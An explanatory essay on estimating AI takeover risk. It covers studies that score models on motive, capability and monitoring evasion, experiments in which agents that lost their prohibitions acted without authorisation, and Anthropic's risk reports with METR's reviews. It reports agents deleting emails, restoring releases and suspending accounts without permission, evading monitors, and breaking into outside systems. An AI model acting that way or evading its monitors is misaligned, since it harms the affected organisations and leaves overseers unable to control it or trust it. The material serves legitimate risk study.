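Suppose 20 AI systems are in use for 10 years, and each has a 0.1 per cent chance of taking over in any given year. That makes 200 chances, so the cumulative probability is

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 18%.

Even if an assessor correctly rated each system 99.9 per cent safe for the coming year, the world could still face almost a one in five chance of takeover over the decade.

Small errors in the yearly figure matter a great deal over long periods. Harms imagines someone who gives humanity a 99 per cent chance of surviving superintelligence in each of the next 100 years, because that sounds reasonable for a year they know little about. The chance of catastrophe over the century is then 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63 per cent. Harms uses the example to mock the practice of filling in each stage with a plausible round number. Multiplying many probabilities makes catastrophe look likely here because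 each one is the chance of surviving a year.

The formula also assumes independence, which is doubtful for systems built in similar ways. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that current training methods are sound and no system will ever take over. There is a 10 per cent chance that the methods are flawed, in which case each system has a 1 per cent chance of takeover each year. The average is still 0.1 per cent, but the cumulative probability is now

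0.10 × (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰) ≈ 8.7%.

This is less than half the earlier figure. A common cause made it more likely that all three steps would happen in the careless world, but here it lowers the chance that at least one system will take over, because the danger is concentrated in the worlds where the methods are flawed.

Carlsmith's 5 per cent already covers every deployed APS system up to 2070, so multiplying it by the number of systems or years would count the same risk repeatedly. Extending the forecast to a later date would raise the probability.

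People can also learn between one opportunity for takeover and the next. In his exchange with Soares, Carlsmith expects people to try systems in limited settings, see what goes wrong and withdraw access when they find problems, rather than deploy them in a single step with almost no idea what will follow. In the last example, ten years without a takeover would cut the chance that the training methods are flawed from 10 per cent to about 1.5 per cent. But that calculation assumes that the systems' chances of takeover stay the same each year. If flawed systems were waiting until they were strong enough to win, ten years without a takeover would be much weaker evidence that the methods were sound.

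## Measuring the steps separately in existing AI systems

Most of the probabilities in calculations like these are guesses. In 2026 two groups of researchers tried to measure some of the underlying factors in existing AI models and see how they combine. Both groups use "loss of control" to mean violations inside contained simulations, such as an agent deleting emails without permission, rather than actually losing control of a real system, which happened in neither study.

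### Scoring 13 models on three factors

Some psychologists and criminologists explain harmful conduct by a combination of motivation, ability and weak control. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, apply the same idea to AI. They test models on three factors, which they divide into 13 aspects:

- *Misaligned motive* covers curiosity, self-preservation, power-seeking, bias in favour of AI, and sycophancy (seeking people's approval at the expense of truth or safety).
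- *Harm-enabling capability* covers autonomy, hacking, and skills relevant to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.
- *Monitoring evasion* covers situational awareness, deliberate underperformance, deception, persuasion and sabotage of monitoring.

METR has also organised an assessment by means, motive and opportunity, as Huang and colleagues point out.

The 13 aspects have 29 tasks between them. To test power-seeking, for example, the researchers gave models multiple-choice questions in which they could choose power although they had no task to complete. They also asked models to plan a task under growing pressure, and checked whether the plans involved gathering resources or authority. Each task produces a score from 0 to 1, where a higher score means more risk. The researchers average the task scores for each aspect and the aspect scores for each factor. They then multiply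 the factors:

overall score = *M* × *C* × *E*,

where *M* is misaligned motive, *C* is harm-enabling capability and *E* is monitoring evasion. They multiply because they believe that a loss of control requires all three at once. The 13 models, which include GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, scored between 0.06 and 0.17. These numbers are not probabilities. They are useful for comparing models, but a score of 0.17 does not mean a 17 per cent chance of anything.

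To check whether the score predicts behaviour, the researchers ran the models through 400 simulated cases, with 20 versions of each of 20 scenarios. Some agents had a chance to change their own training without authorisation. Others could undermine a competing agent, pursue a hidden aim, or get other agents to help them past a restriction. Another model, GPT-4.1, acted as the monitor and reviewed each agent's actions. A case counted as a failure only if the agent achieved the harmful objective and the monitor missed it.

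Across the 13 models, the overall score had a correlation of 0.84 with the average failure rate. The researchers also compared individual scenarios, using only the aspects that each scenario involved, and found a correlation of 0.57 across all 260 pairs of a model and a scenario. Squaring these correlations shows that a straight line accounts for about 71 per cent of the variation in the models' average failure rates, but only 32 per cent of the variation across the pairs. The score was therefore a fairly good guide to which models failed most often, and a much poorer guide to how often a particular model would fail in a particular scenario.

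Thirteen models is also a small sample. For a correlation of 0.84 among 13 independent models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.54 to 0.95. These models are not fully independent, since five belong to Alibaba's Qwen family.

GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar capability scores, but Gemini 3 Pro failed more often, which Huang and colleagues attribute to a difference in monitoring evasion. Capability scores alone would not have predicted the difference in failure rates, which supports measuring the factors separately.

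### Whether the cases favour the score

The researchers built every scenario from one aspect of each factor, and a failure required the agent both to take the harmful action and to get it past the monitor. Models with high scores on those aspects were therefore always likely to fail more often. The correlation between scores and failures could still have been low because the tasks differ. For example, a model might choose power in a multiple-choice question but decline it ten steps into a job. The study is good evidence that short tests of these factors predict longer tests of the same factors, but weak evidence that these factors explain failures elsewhere.

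Some scenarios also supply the motive. In one, a security agent has instructions to keep a hidden copy of malicious software that it was supposed to destroy, so an agent that keeps the copy is following its prompt. This is a useful test of whether a model will adopt a harmful aim when given one, but a model could fail it without any tendency to form such an aim by itself.

A more independent check would be to score models before release and see whether the scores predict which ones later cause incidents in ordinary use. Nobody would have designed those situations around the three factors.

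The results also don't show whether multiplying is the right way to combine the factors. Multiplying matters most when a model lacks one factor completely. For example, a model that scores 0.9 for capability, 0.9 for evasion and 0 for motive gets an overall score of 0, although its factor scores average 0.6. But none of the 13 models lacked a factor completely. No factor score can exceed 1, so a model with an overall score of 0.06 must have scored at least 0.06 on every factor.

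A follow-up on one model, Qwen3.5-27B, does not settle the matter. At first the model failed in 32 per cent of cases. Extra training against its worst motive scores cut this to 25 per cent. Telling the monitor about the model's particular weaknesses cut it to 30 per cent, and doing both cut it to 22 per cent. If the two effects multiply, the combined rate should be

0.32 × (0.25 / 0.32) × (0.30 / 0.32) ≈ 23.4%.

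If they simply add, it should be 32 − 7 − 2 = 23 per cent. The observed figure fits both about equally well.

### What the three factors leave out

The three factors leave out opportunity. Monitoring evasion is a property of the model. Alder, the invented system from the first section, would be more dangerous with the passwords to its customers' systems than in its sealed building without them, but it would get the same score.

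Every model in the main comparison faced the same kind of monitor, so the results could not show how much a better or worse monitor would matter. The follow-up came closer to varying opportunity, because a better-informed monitor changes the model's surroundings but not the model itself. The improvement from 32 to 30 per cent amounts to only about eight of the 400 cases.

Monitoring evasion also combines what a model can do with what it tends to do. The models averaged 0.71 on situational awareness, which includes recognising that a monitor is present, but only 0.18 on deliberate underperformance and 0.21 on sabotage. Most of them could tell they were being monitored but did little to counter it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised its situation well but seldom acted against monitoring, while Gemini 3 Pro did so more readily.

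The motive score measures more than a motive for takeover. One of its tests counts how often a model asks the user to clarify an ambiguous request. Most users would welcome the question, but asking it raises the model's score for curiosity and therefore for misaligned motive. Sycophancy also raises the score. It is a fault, but giving way whenever a user pushes back is little evidence of a motive for takeover. Power-seeking is only one of the five aspects, so a model that scored 0 on it and 0.4 on each of the other four would still have a motive score of 0.32.

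The extra training of Qwen3.5-27B, for example, targeted self-preservation, bias in favour of AI and sycophancy, but left out power-seeking because the model already scored fairly low on it. The training still reduced failures. Someone worried about takeover would learn more from the power-seeking score than from the average.

The factors do not vary independently. When the researchers let Qwen models reason at length before answering, the motive scores rose by 18 to 33 per cent, and the models generally became more capable too. Because one design choice can raise both motive and capability, it is unsafe to multiply their separate averages.

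### An experiment that varies opportunity

Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Boundary*, changed the situation that agents were in. The researchers, who work at the Chinese technology company Tencent, gave agents ordinary jobs such as sorting a mailbox or recovering a failed software release. They switched three conditions on or off:

- *Goal pressure* adds urgency to the job, such as an approaching deadline, without giving the agent any new permissions.
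- *Constraint degradation* removes information about what the agent must not do. The software that runs an agent often replaces a long history with a summary, and here the summary left out the prohibitions.
- *Unsafe opportunity* gives the agent a working tool for doing something it has no authorisation to do. It can always finish safely without the tool, by reporting a problem or asking for approval if necessary.

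Three conditions with two settings each make eight combinations. Five models did six kinds of work five times under each combination, for a total of 1,200 runs. Later experiments added 600 more. The researchers counted a violation only when an agent carried out an unauthorised action that had an effect in the simulated environment. Thinking about such an action, or trying it and getting blocked, did not count.

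| | No unsafe tool | Unsafe tool available |
|---|---|---|
| Agent can still see the prohibitions | 0% | 9.33% |
| Summary leaves out the prohibitions | 0% | 55% |

Each figure comes from 300 runs, half of them with goal pressure.

In one example, a software release had failed. The operator asked the agent to prepare a plan for restoring the previous version but not to carry it out, and to wait for the person in charge if a preliminary check failed. The check failed, but the summary then omitted the instruction to wait. It included only the goal and the fact that the previous version was available, and the agent restored that version without permission. When the summary included the instruction, the same model stopped and asked.

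The two zeros in the table follow from the definitions. A violation requires an unauthorised action that takes effect, and agents without the unsafe tool had no such action to take. The zeros confirm that the simulation worked as intended, but they are not evidence of how agents behave.

This also affects a more impressive-looking number. Ying and colleagues report that missing prohibitions and unsafe opportunity together add 45.7 percentage points beyond what their separate effects would predict. The calculation is

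(55 − 9.33) − (0 − 0) ≈ 45.7.

Since the last two numbers had to be zero, the result reflects only the effect of hiding the prohibitions from agents that were able to break them. This large effect is the main finding.

The researchers then tested ten other kinds of work, always with goal pressure and an unsafe tool. Agents committed violations in 62 per cent of 250 runs when the summary left out the prohibitions, and in none of 250 runs when the agents could still see the prohibitions. In four of these kinds of work, the researchers also tested a summary that kept the prohibitions. Agents committed no violations with that summary, compared with 87 per cent of runs when the summary left the prohibitions out. So shortening an agent's history did not itself cause the violations.

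Zero in 250 runs is strong evidence that clear instructions work, but not proof that they always do. A true rate of about 1.2 per cent would still produce zero in 250 runs one time in twenty. In the first experiment, agents broke visible prohibitions in 9.33 per cent of runs.

A written rule, such as the one requiring an engineer to approve Alder's switching orders, works only if the agent is disposed to follow it. These experiments show that the rule must also still be in the text the agent is working from. A rule built into the control software would still apply if a summary left it out.

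However, these agents could use only the tools in the simulation, so they could not create their own opportunities the way OpenAI's agents did in the attack on Hugging Face.

### Goal pressure is not a misaligned motive

Goal pressure had a small effect, raising the violation rate from 14.5 to 17.7 per cent across all conditions, and from 49.3 to 60.7 per cent when the prohibitions were missing and the unsafe tool was available. A deadline gives an agent a stronger reason to finish the job its operator assigned, and that job was legitimate throughout. The researchers did not try to give any agent a goal that conflicted with its operator's, so the results do not show that motive matters little to the risk of takeover.

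Many of the violations would not count as attempts to gain power. An agent that has lost track of a prohibition may exceed its authority unknowingly, and some of the forbidden actions, such as deleting emails, bring little or no power. In Carlsmith's terms, much of this behaviour looks more like a mistake from missing information than misaligned behaviour from a bad objective.

The models' propensities still made a difference. In the ten later kinds of work, with the prohibitions missing, violation rates ranged from 30 per cent for hy4-preview to 92 per cent for minimax-m2.7. In one case, hy4-preview and deepseek-v4-flash had lost the same instruction, and a summary described a group of abusive accounts as ready for enforcement. Hy4-preview asked a manager to approve the suspensions, while deepseek-v4-flash suspended five accounts at once.

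That tendency is worth measuring because operators cannot write a rule for every situation. But it is very different from a motive for takeover. A model that always checked before suspending an account might still behave differently if it had a strong goal that human control obstructed.

### Three grounds for calling a risk low

A developer has to judge from evidence like this whether a model is safe enough to use. It can conclude that the risk is low for any of three reasons: the model is unable to do the harm, the developer is restricting it well enough, or the model has no motive to do it. Alder's versions from the first section illustrate each reason.

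| Ground | Example | Evidence that would support it | What could end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inability | Alder's weak predecessor, with the same goal and passwords | Tests in which the model tries its hardest | A more capable model, or more copies and better tools |
| Restriction | Alder in its sealed building | Determined efforts by testers to get past the barriers and monitoring | Wider access, a fault in a barrier, or a model that can defeat it |
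| Good motives | The Alder that is content to obey | Behaviour in many different situations, and inspection of the model's reasoning | New training, or a situation that the tests did not cover |

Real safety arguments usually combine the grounds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is a detailed example. It covers models that existed on 15 July, including Mythos 5 and Model 2, a somewhat more capable model that Anthropic uses only internally. The company rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The rating covers eight ways a model might contribute to a catastrophe, such as undermining safety research or copying itself to outside computers, and is not an estimate of the probability of takeover.

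Anthropic divides misalignment into three types. *Known* misalignment is the kind it has reason to think its models probably have. *Unknown severe pervasive* misalignment would appear across a wide range of inputs, so training and testing ought to reveal it. *Unknown severe context-dependent* misalignment would appear only in conditions narrow enough for testing to miss. For each type,

risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it occurs × share of that harm left unmitigated,

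and the company adds the three results together. The three terms correspond roughly to motive, to capability combined with how bad the motive is, and to the defences around the model.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, calls this an accounting identity, meaning it is true by definition. He doubts that anyone can measure its terms. The last term is particularly easy to misjudge because it is a share of harm, not of incidents. Suppose a model causes 99 incidents that each do 1 unit of harm and one incident that does 901 units. A monitor that stops only the small ones prevents 99 per cent of the incidents but 9.9 per cent of the harm.

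Anthropic's argument consists of eight claims. Six of them correspond to the grounds above.

| Claim, in short | Main ground |
|---|---|
| 1. The models probably lack strong covert capabilities | Inability |
| 2. Known misalignment has a low expected harm | Good motives, in that the known flaws seem limited |
| 3. Unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely | Good motives |
| 4. Unknown severe context-dependent misalignment has a low expected harm | Good motives and inability |
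| 5. Anthropic would probably mitigate catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment | Restriction |
| 6. It would be somewhat likely to mitigate catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment | Restriction |

The other two claims are that the eight pathways cover the dangers well enough and that the risk of someone deliberately building a misaligned model is low.

### Why the grounds depend on one another

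*Covert capabilities* are abilities that would let a model act against its overseers without their noticing. The claim that models lack them supports most of the other claims. A long record without serious misbehaviour is good evidence that a model has no serious flaw if the model could not hide one, but much weaker evidence if it could. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if models had covert capabilities.

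A calculation with invented numbers shows how much depends on it. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a new model has a severe flaw in its motives, and that tests never find a flaw where there is none. If the model cannot hide the flaw, the tests reveal it 95 per cent of the time. After a clean result, the chance that the model is flawed is

(0.10 × 0.05) / (0.10 × 0.05 + 0.90) ≈ 0.6%.

If the model can hide the flaw well enough that the tests reveal it only 20 per cent of the time, the chance after the same clean result is

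(0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90) ≈ 8.2%.

The same ability would also make monitoring less effective once the model was in use. If it raised the share of harm left unmitigated from 10 to 60 per cent, the product of these two terms would be almost 90 times larger, even if the expected harm from a flaw stayed the same. An assessor who treated inability, restriction and good motives as three separate protections would badly underestimate the chance that all three fail together.

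Mowshowitz raises a related objection to the sixth claim. He argues that any pervasive misalignment that is still unknown must have escaped every check so far, so he sees little reason to expect the company to catch it in time to prevent harm. He also doubts that context-dependent misalignment is much less dangerous than the pervasive kind, since it might appear when the model has a lot to gain or is confident that nobody is testing it.

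Safeguards that rely on restriction and on motive have already failed together on a smaller scale. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access to the real internet. Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts and at first missed the fourth, from January. A later search of some 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

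Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes these incidents, and another in tests by the UK AI Security Institute, both to failed security and to two problems with the models: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. Mowshowitz takes the delay in finding the incidents as a reason to doubt that Anthropic would notice something worse. The later search is some reassurance, but monitoring has to work quickly to limit harm.

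### METR's review

METR reviewed the misalignment section of the August report and agreed with its rating, but for a different reason. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote that their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and they put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

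Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they did not test the models themselves. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it removed nothing and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

The matching "low" ratings from Anthropic and METR therefore hide a disagreement about how much of the support for that rating would remain if the models became more capable. On Anthropic's account, good motives and working safeguards would still offer some protection, but on METR's, the most dependable reason for the rating would be gone.

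### Why a claim based on inability expires

A claim that a model cannot do some kind of harm applies only to that model, with the tools and number of copies the assessors assumed. It does not carry over to the next model, which AI companies are trying to make more capable. Restrictions and good motives can also fail, but developers do not set out to remove them.

The claim can also suddenly stop being true. A model that usually fails a long task may need only a modest improvement to usually succeed, as in the earlier example of a 20-step plan. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its own assessment that capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale.

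One response is to say in advance which models a claim covers. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) explains that Anthropic argued the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible, and that this assessment would also apply to future models within a specified scope. With a stated scope, readers can at least tell when they need a new argument.

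In February 2026 Anthropic argued that its models posed a very low catastrophic risk from automating research and development. The argument covered only Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, so it did not apply to Mythos Preview, a large advance on Opus 4.6. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the February report did not adequately support its conclusion even for the models it covered.

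By the summer the margin had narrowed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR's review of the misalignment section also appeared more than three months after the end of the period Anthropic's report covered. Even an accurate finding that a model lacks a capability can therefore be out of date by the time anyone outside the company has checked it.

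To keep calling the risk low once a model is no longer too weak to take over, a developer has to show that its restrictions would withstand the stronger model or that the model's motives are good. Evidence about motives is harder to obtain. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) states that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful AI systems might try to seize control. Companies publish their models' results on alignment tests, but outsiders find it hard to tell whether training improved the models' motives or only taught them to do well on the tests.

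## How forecasts confuse the steps

Even with perfect measurements of existing models, a forecast is useful only if the forecaster specifies what it predicts. People who discuss AI risk often ask one another for their "p(doom)", or probability of disaster. *Varieties of doom* argues that treating "doom" as an abstraction mixes up different outcomes and the different ways they might come about.

### What a forecast can be about

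| Target | What would settle the question | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| APS systems exist | Tests against the best humans, plus evidence that a system plans with a realistic model of what power would bring it | Whether such systems could defeat human opposition, or would want to |
| Takeover capability | Only a takeover would prove it; short of that, expert judgement based on tests, with stated resources and opposition | Whether the systems will get the access they need, and whether they will try |
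| A serious attempt | An investigation that finds AI systems seized something substantial, partly to gain power | Whether a later attempt would succeed |
| The point of no return | Hindsight, if anything | When a takeover will follow, or whether it will |
| Disempowerment | Evidence that people can no longer overrule AI systems, and never will | Whether AI systems sought power, and how people live afterwards |
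| Extinction | No human is alive | Whether AI systems acted on their own goals or on somebody's orders |

These targets need not occur in the order the table lists them. The last chance to reduce the risk could pass before any system has takeover capability, and a weak system could make a serious attempt and fail. But the probability of some targets limits the probability of others. Extinction would also end people's power to decide their future, so nobody should give it a higher probability than disempowerment. Someone who expects AI systems to rule over a living population might give 20 per cent to disempowerment and only 2 per cent to extinction.

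Ord uses "existential risk" to cover both outcomes, but many people use it to mean extinction alone. The mathematician Gowers (2026) avoids this ambiguity in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* by stating at the start that "x-risk" in his post means extinction by AI.

Polls can have the same problem. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) cites a September survey of about 2,300 people by Blue Rose Research, a Democratic-aligned firm whose critics accuse it of asking leading questions about AI. Of those surveyed, 64 per cent thought it at least somewhat likely that advanced AI would eventually threaten humanity's survival. Someone who expects AI systems to become able to kill everyone, but never to try, could reasonably have agreed, so the survey does not show how many people expect extinction.

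### Two forecasters who both say 6 per cent

Suppose two invented forecasters, Ines and Omar, each estimate the probability that AI systems will take over by the end of 2035.

| | Ines | Omar |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover capability by the end of 2035 | 10% | 90% |
| Takeover by then, given that capability | 60% | 6.7% |
| Takeover by the end of 2035 | 6% | 6% |

A newspaper that printed only the last row, the probability of takeover, would report that the forecasts agree. Its readers could not work out the probability of capability in the first row, because a 6 per cent chance of takeover is compatible with any probability of capability from 6 to 100 per cent.

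Their disagreement matters for policy. A ban that reliably prevented anyone from building systems with takeover capability until 2036 would reduce both estimates to zero. By Ines's figures, in 100 imagined futures the ban would hold back capable systems in 10 and prevent a takeover in 6 of those. By Omar's, it would hold them back in 90 and prevent a takeover in 6, so it would also delay whatever good those systems would have done in the other 84.

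If a trustworthy assessment found that AI systems could take over, Ines would raise her estimate to about 60 per cent, while Omar would barely change his. Ines should therefore care a great deal about early warnings of capability. Omar has more reason to work on whatever he expects to keep capable systems safe, such as good training or strong defences, and on making sure it lasts.

The cutoff date also hides a difference in long-run risk. If both are certain that takeover capability will eventually arrive, and expect the odds of the later steps to stay the same, Ines's long-run estimate is 60 per cent and Omar's is 6.7 per cent.

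### A capability date is not a takeover date

People may mistake a forecast that AI will be able to take over by 2030 for a forecast that it will take over in 2030. Omar, for example, thinks AI will very probably be able to take over by the end of 2035, but that people will most likely still be in charge then. Systems capable of takeover might lack access, have no motive, wait for better odds, or try and fail.

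A capability date is better read as the earliest date on which a takeover could succeed. The forecaster still has to estimate the probability of a takeover within a stated period after that date. The point of no return may come before the capability date, so prevention may have to happen earlier too.

### What the absence of a takeover shows

An AI capable of taking over might not have done so because it was contained or had no motive. The absence of a takeover so far therefore doesn't prove that no AI is capable of one. It is stronger evidence of incapability if a capable system would probably have acted by now.

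Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that a new system is capable of takeover, and that a capable system would have a 5 per cent chance of taking over in its first year. After a year without a takeover, the chance that it is capable is

(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5) ≈ 49%.

The absence of an AI takeover so far is strong evidence that AI systems are incapable of one only for someone who already believes that a capable system would very probably have acted. Suppose we start the year thinking there is a 50 per cent chance that a system is capable of taking over. If a capable system would have had a 90 per cent chance of doing so during the year, a year without a takeover lowers our estimate to about 9 per cent. If a capable system would have been very unlikely to act, our estimate barely changes. There are better reasons to think that today's models can't take over, such as their trouble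 keeping control of computers once people notice.

### Good behaviour, inability and good motives

A similar mistake is to conclude that a model cannot break into other companies' computers because it never has. It may have lacked the motive or the opportunity. To find out what it can do, an assessor has to draw out its best performance in a contained test.

The opposite mistake is to credit a weak model with good motives. Alder's weak predecessor, from the first section, never seized a data centre, but only because it couldn't, so its record is little evidence of what a stronger successor will do. Evidence about motives has to come from cases where a model could do something harmful, knew it could, and had some reason to. If a model found a useful password, expected nobody to notice its use, and still left it alone, that is some evidence of restraint.

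Franzen instead infers good motives from great ability. He believes that any AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would also be intelligent enough to value humanity's survival. Intelligence would help such an AI understand why people want to survive, but it could understand that goal without sharing it, as Carlsmith's example of an AI trained to lose at chess illustrates. Franzen also argues that people could fight back with the help of comparably powerful AI systems. This argument is about the opposition a takeover would face, so it could be right even if his claim about motives is wrong.

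### Low risk does not mean long timelines

A forecaster may give takeover a low probability because they think capable systems are a long way off, or because they think such systems will arrive soon and be safe. The superforecasters who assessed Carlsmith's premises put the overall risk at only 1 per cent, even though they thought APS systems more likely to be feasible by 2070 than Carlsmith did.

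A high risk estimate does not imply short timelines either. Ines expects capable systems later than Omar does, but she thinks the eventual danger is much greater. The only reliable way to learn when a forecaster expects capable systems is to ask separately.

### Discounting for motive twice

Suppose a forecaster puts the chance that capable systems will exist and have enough access at 50 per cent, the chance that they will then have a motive that leads to an attempt at 20 per cent, and the chance that the attempt will succeed at 60 per cent. The product is 6 per cent. A reader sees only the total and objects that an AI would also have to want power, which seems about 20 per cent likely. The reader then multiplies 6 per cent by 20 per cent and gets 1.2 per cent, which counts the motive step twice.

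A reader who disagrees about motive should replace the forecaster's figure instead of adding another. If the reader thinks a motive is only 10 per cent likely, the total becomes

0.50 × 0.10 × 0.60 = 3%.

Adjusting a forecast for motive requires knowing what probability of motive it already includes. A forecast of capability alone includes none, so a reader who uses it to forecast takeover needs to account for motive once.

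### Conditional and unconditional figures

*The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), an introduction to AI risk from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives human extinction as the expected outcome if researchers build superintelligent AI with anything like current methods. Christiano made a similar conditional claim in September 2026, when he joined OpenAI's board. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), he expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it "without more robust alignment", and he wrote that most people could then die.

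Neither claim includes a probability that people will actually build superintelligence that way. Suppose someone gives extinction a 90 per cent chance if developers build it with current methods, and thinks there is a 15 per cent chance that they will do so in the next ten years. This route then contributes

0.15 × 0.90 = 13.5%

to the probability of extinction. One journalist might quote the 90 per cent and another the 13.5, and readers would think they had interviewed two people who disagreed. To compare a conditional figure with an unconditional one, a reader has to multiply it by the probability of its condition and then add the risk from cases in which the condition does not hold.

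Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that AI development is not a roll of the dice with "some fixed, random probability of disaster", because the risk depends on what developers and societies choose to do. An unconditional forecast can still be meaningful, since a forecaster can also estimate what people will choose. But someone deciding between two policies needs the probability of disaster under each, which a single overall figure doesn't provide.

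### Amodei's warning about the internet

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Amodei discussed the attack on Hugging Face and said he thought a swarm of agents with greater capabilities but "a similar level of *misalignment*" could have done catastrophic damage. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm "could be capable of taking over the entire internet" by building a lasting botnet (a network of hijacked computers under common control), and that this could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

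This is a tentative forecast of capability, with no probability attached, and it concerns the internet rather than humanity. The damage Amodei mentions is less than the trillion dollars in Carlsmith's fourth premise, and Steckler points out that much military equipment is offline. Amodei also assumes the level of misalignment instead of forecasting it. The assumption has some basis, since the agents in July did attack another company, though mostly to get a passing score.

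His 6 to 12 months run from March to September 2027. If they pass without a giant botnet, he may still have been right about what a swarm could do. If AI agents do build one, that would show they had both the capability and the opportunity, and chose to act.

TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* kept the words "could be capable of" in its headline. The headline of *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could 'take over the entire Internet'* (Franzen, 2026) left out "capable of", although the article quotes the full sentence. The summary of *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reads that swarms "could take over the internet as soon as six months from now", which leaves out both "capable of" and the later end of the range.

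With "capable of" gone, a reader can easily take Amodei's claim about ability as a prediction of an event.

The Associated Press story that ABC News published as *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) kept Amodei's point about ability, that a swarm "might be able to" take over the internet, but added "unless companies devoted more time" to safeguards. In his original sentence, the condition about guardrails applies to how much the damage would grow afterwards. The addition fairly summarizes why he wants to slow down, but it makes his forecast conditional.

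Security specialists then disputed the warning. Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, reports several objections that bear on different steps:

- *Capability.* Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify said that taking over the entire internet would be nearly impossible and very expensive. The internet consists of many different networks and technologies.
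- *Resources and opportunity.* Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, said an AI swarm needs models and computing power, whereas an ordinary botnet costs little to run. Companies can monitor and cut off commercial models, and attackers who use open models still have to pay for computing.
- *Opportunity.* Sabin notes that the agents in July were taking part in a hacking test with their safety classifiers switched off.

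None of these objections concerns motive. Lee's point about cost is weaker for agents inside an AI company, because they would use the company's computers until somebody stopped them.

Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel told Sabin that swarms can already do many billions of dollars of damage just by compromising a few widely used software providers. Dhamani could accept that and still think a takeover of the whole internet is nearly impossible. Dhamani said it would be more useful to ask what "take over" means in practice. If Amodei had specified, for example, control of a tenth of all connected computers for a month, his critics could have said whether they disagreed.

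### Hubinger's estimate of extinction

A few days earlier, the researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team, agreed that "AI could kill all humans" and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes both posts in full.

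Hubinger's figure is most naturally read as an unconditional forecast of extinction caused by AI before September 2036. On that reading, he should also give more than 10 per cent to disempowerment by then, and he might give much more. The figure gives almost no information about when he expects AI to be capable of takeover. He does not say in that sentence whether AI systems would act on their own goals, though he goes on to say that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

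The wording is somewhat ambiguous because "it" refers back to a sentence about what AI *could* do. The headlines from CBS News (*Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*) and Tom's Hardware (*More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*) have the same problem. Read literally, a chance that AI "could" kill everyone is the probability that AI is capable of doing so. Omar might put that probability at 90 per cent and the probability of extinction at less than 6 per cent. Axios's later article on the extinction debate and Gold's *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (2026) report the figure more clearly, as the chance that extinction happens.

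*Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026) reproduces Hubinger's post accurately but makes two changes when summarising it. The headline leaves out "more than", and the opening sentence says there is a 10 per cent chance "without proper safeguards", a condition Hubinger did not state. If there were a 50 per cent chance of proper safeguards, and they removed the risk completely, a 10 per cent chance without them would be a 5 per cent chance overall.

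Hubinger also wrote that "the risk from present models is low", as the radio station Gaydio reported. This doesn't imply long timelines, because his concern is that AI will build smarter versions of itself, which he said was happening faster than expected. His low estimate for today's models is consistent with his high one for the decade if he expects much more capable models soon.

Axios began its article by saying that three Anthropic researchers had warned AI could destroy humans "this decade". That matches Coxon's deadline of about 2030, but Hubinger's ten years end in 2036. The third researcher, Samuel Marks, spoke of "the next few years" and of "extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", which includes outcomes other than extinction. Neither Coxon nor Marks gave a probability.

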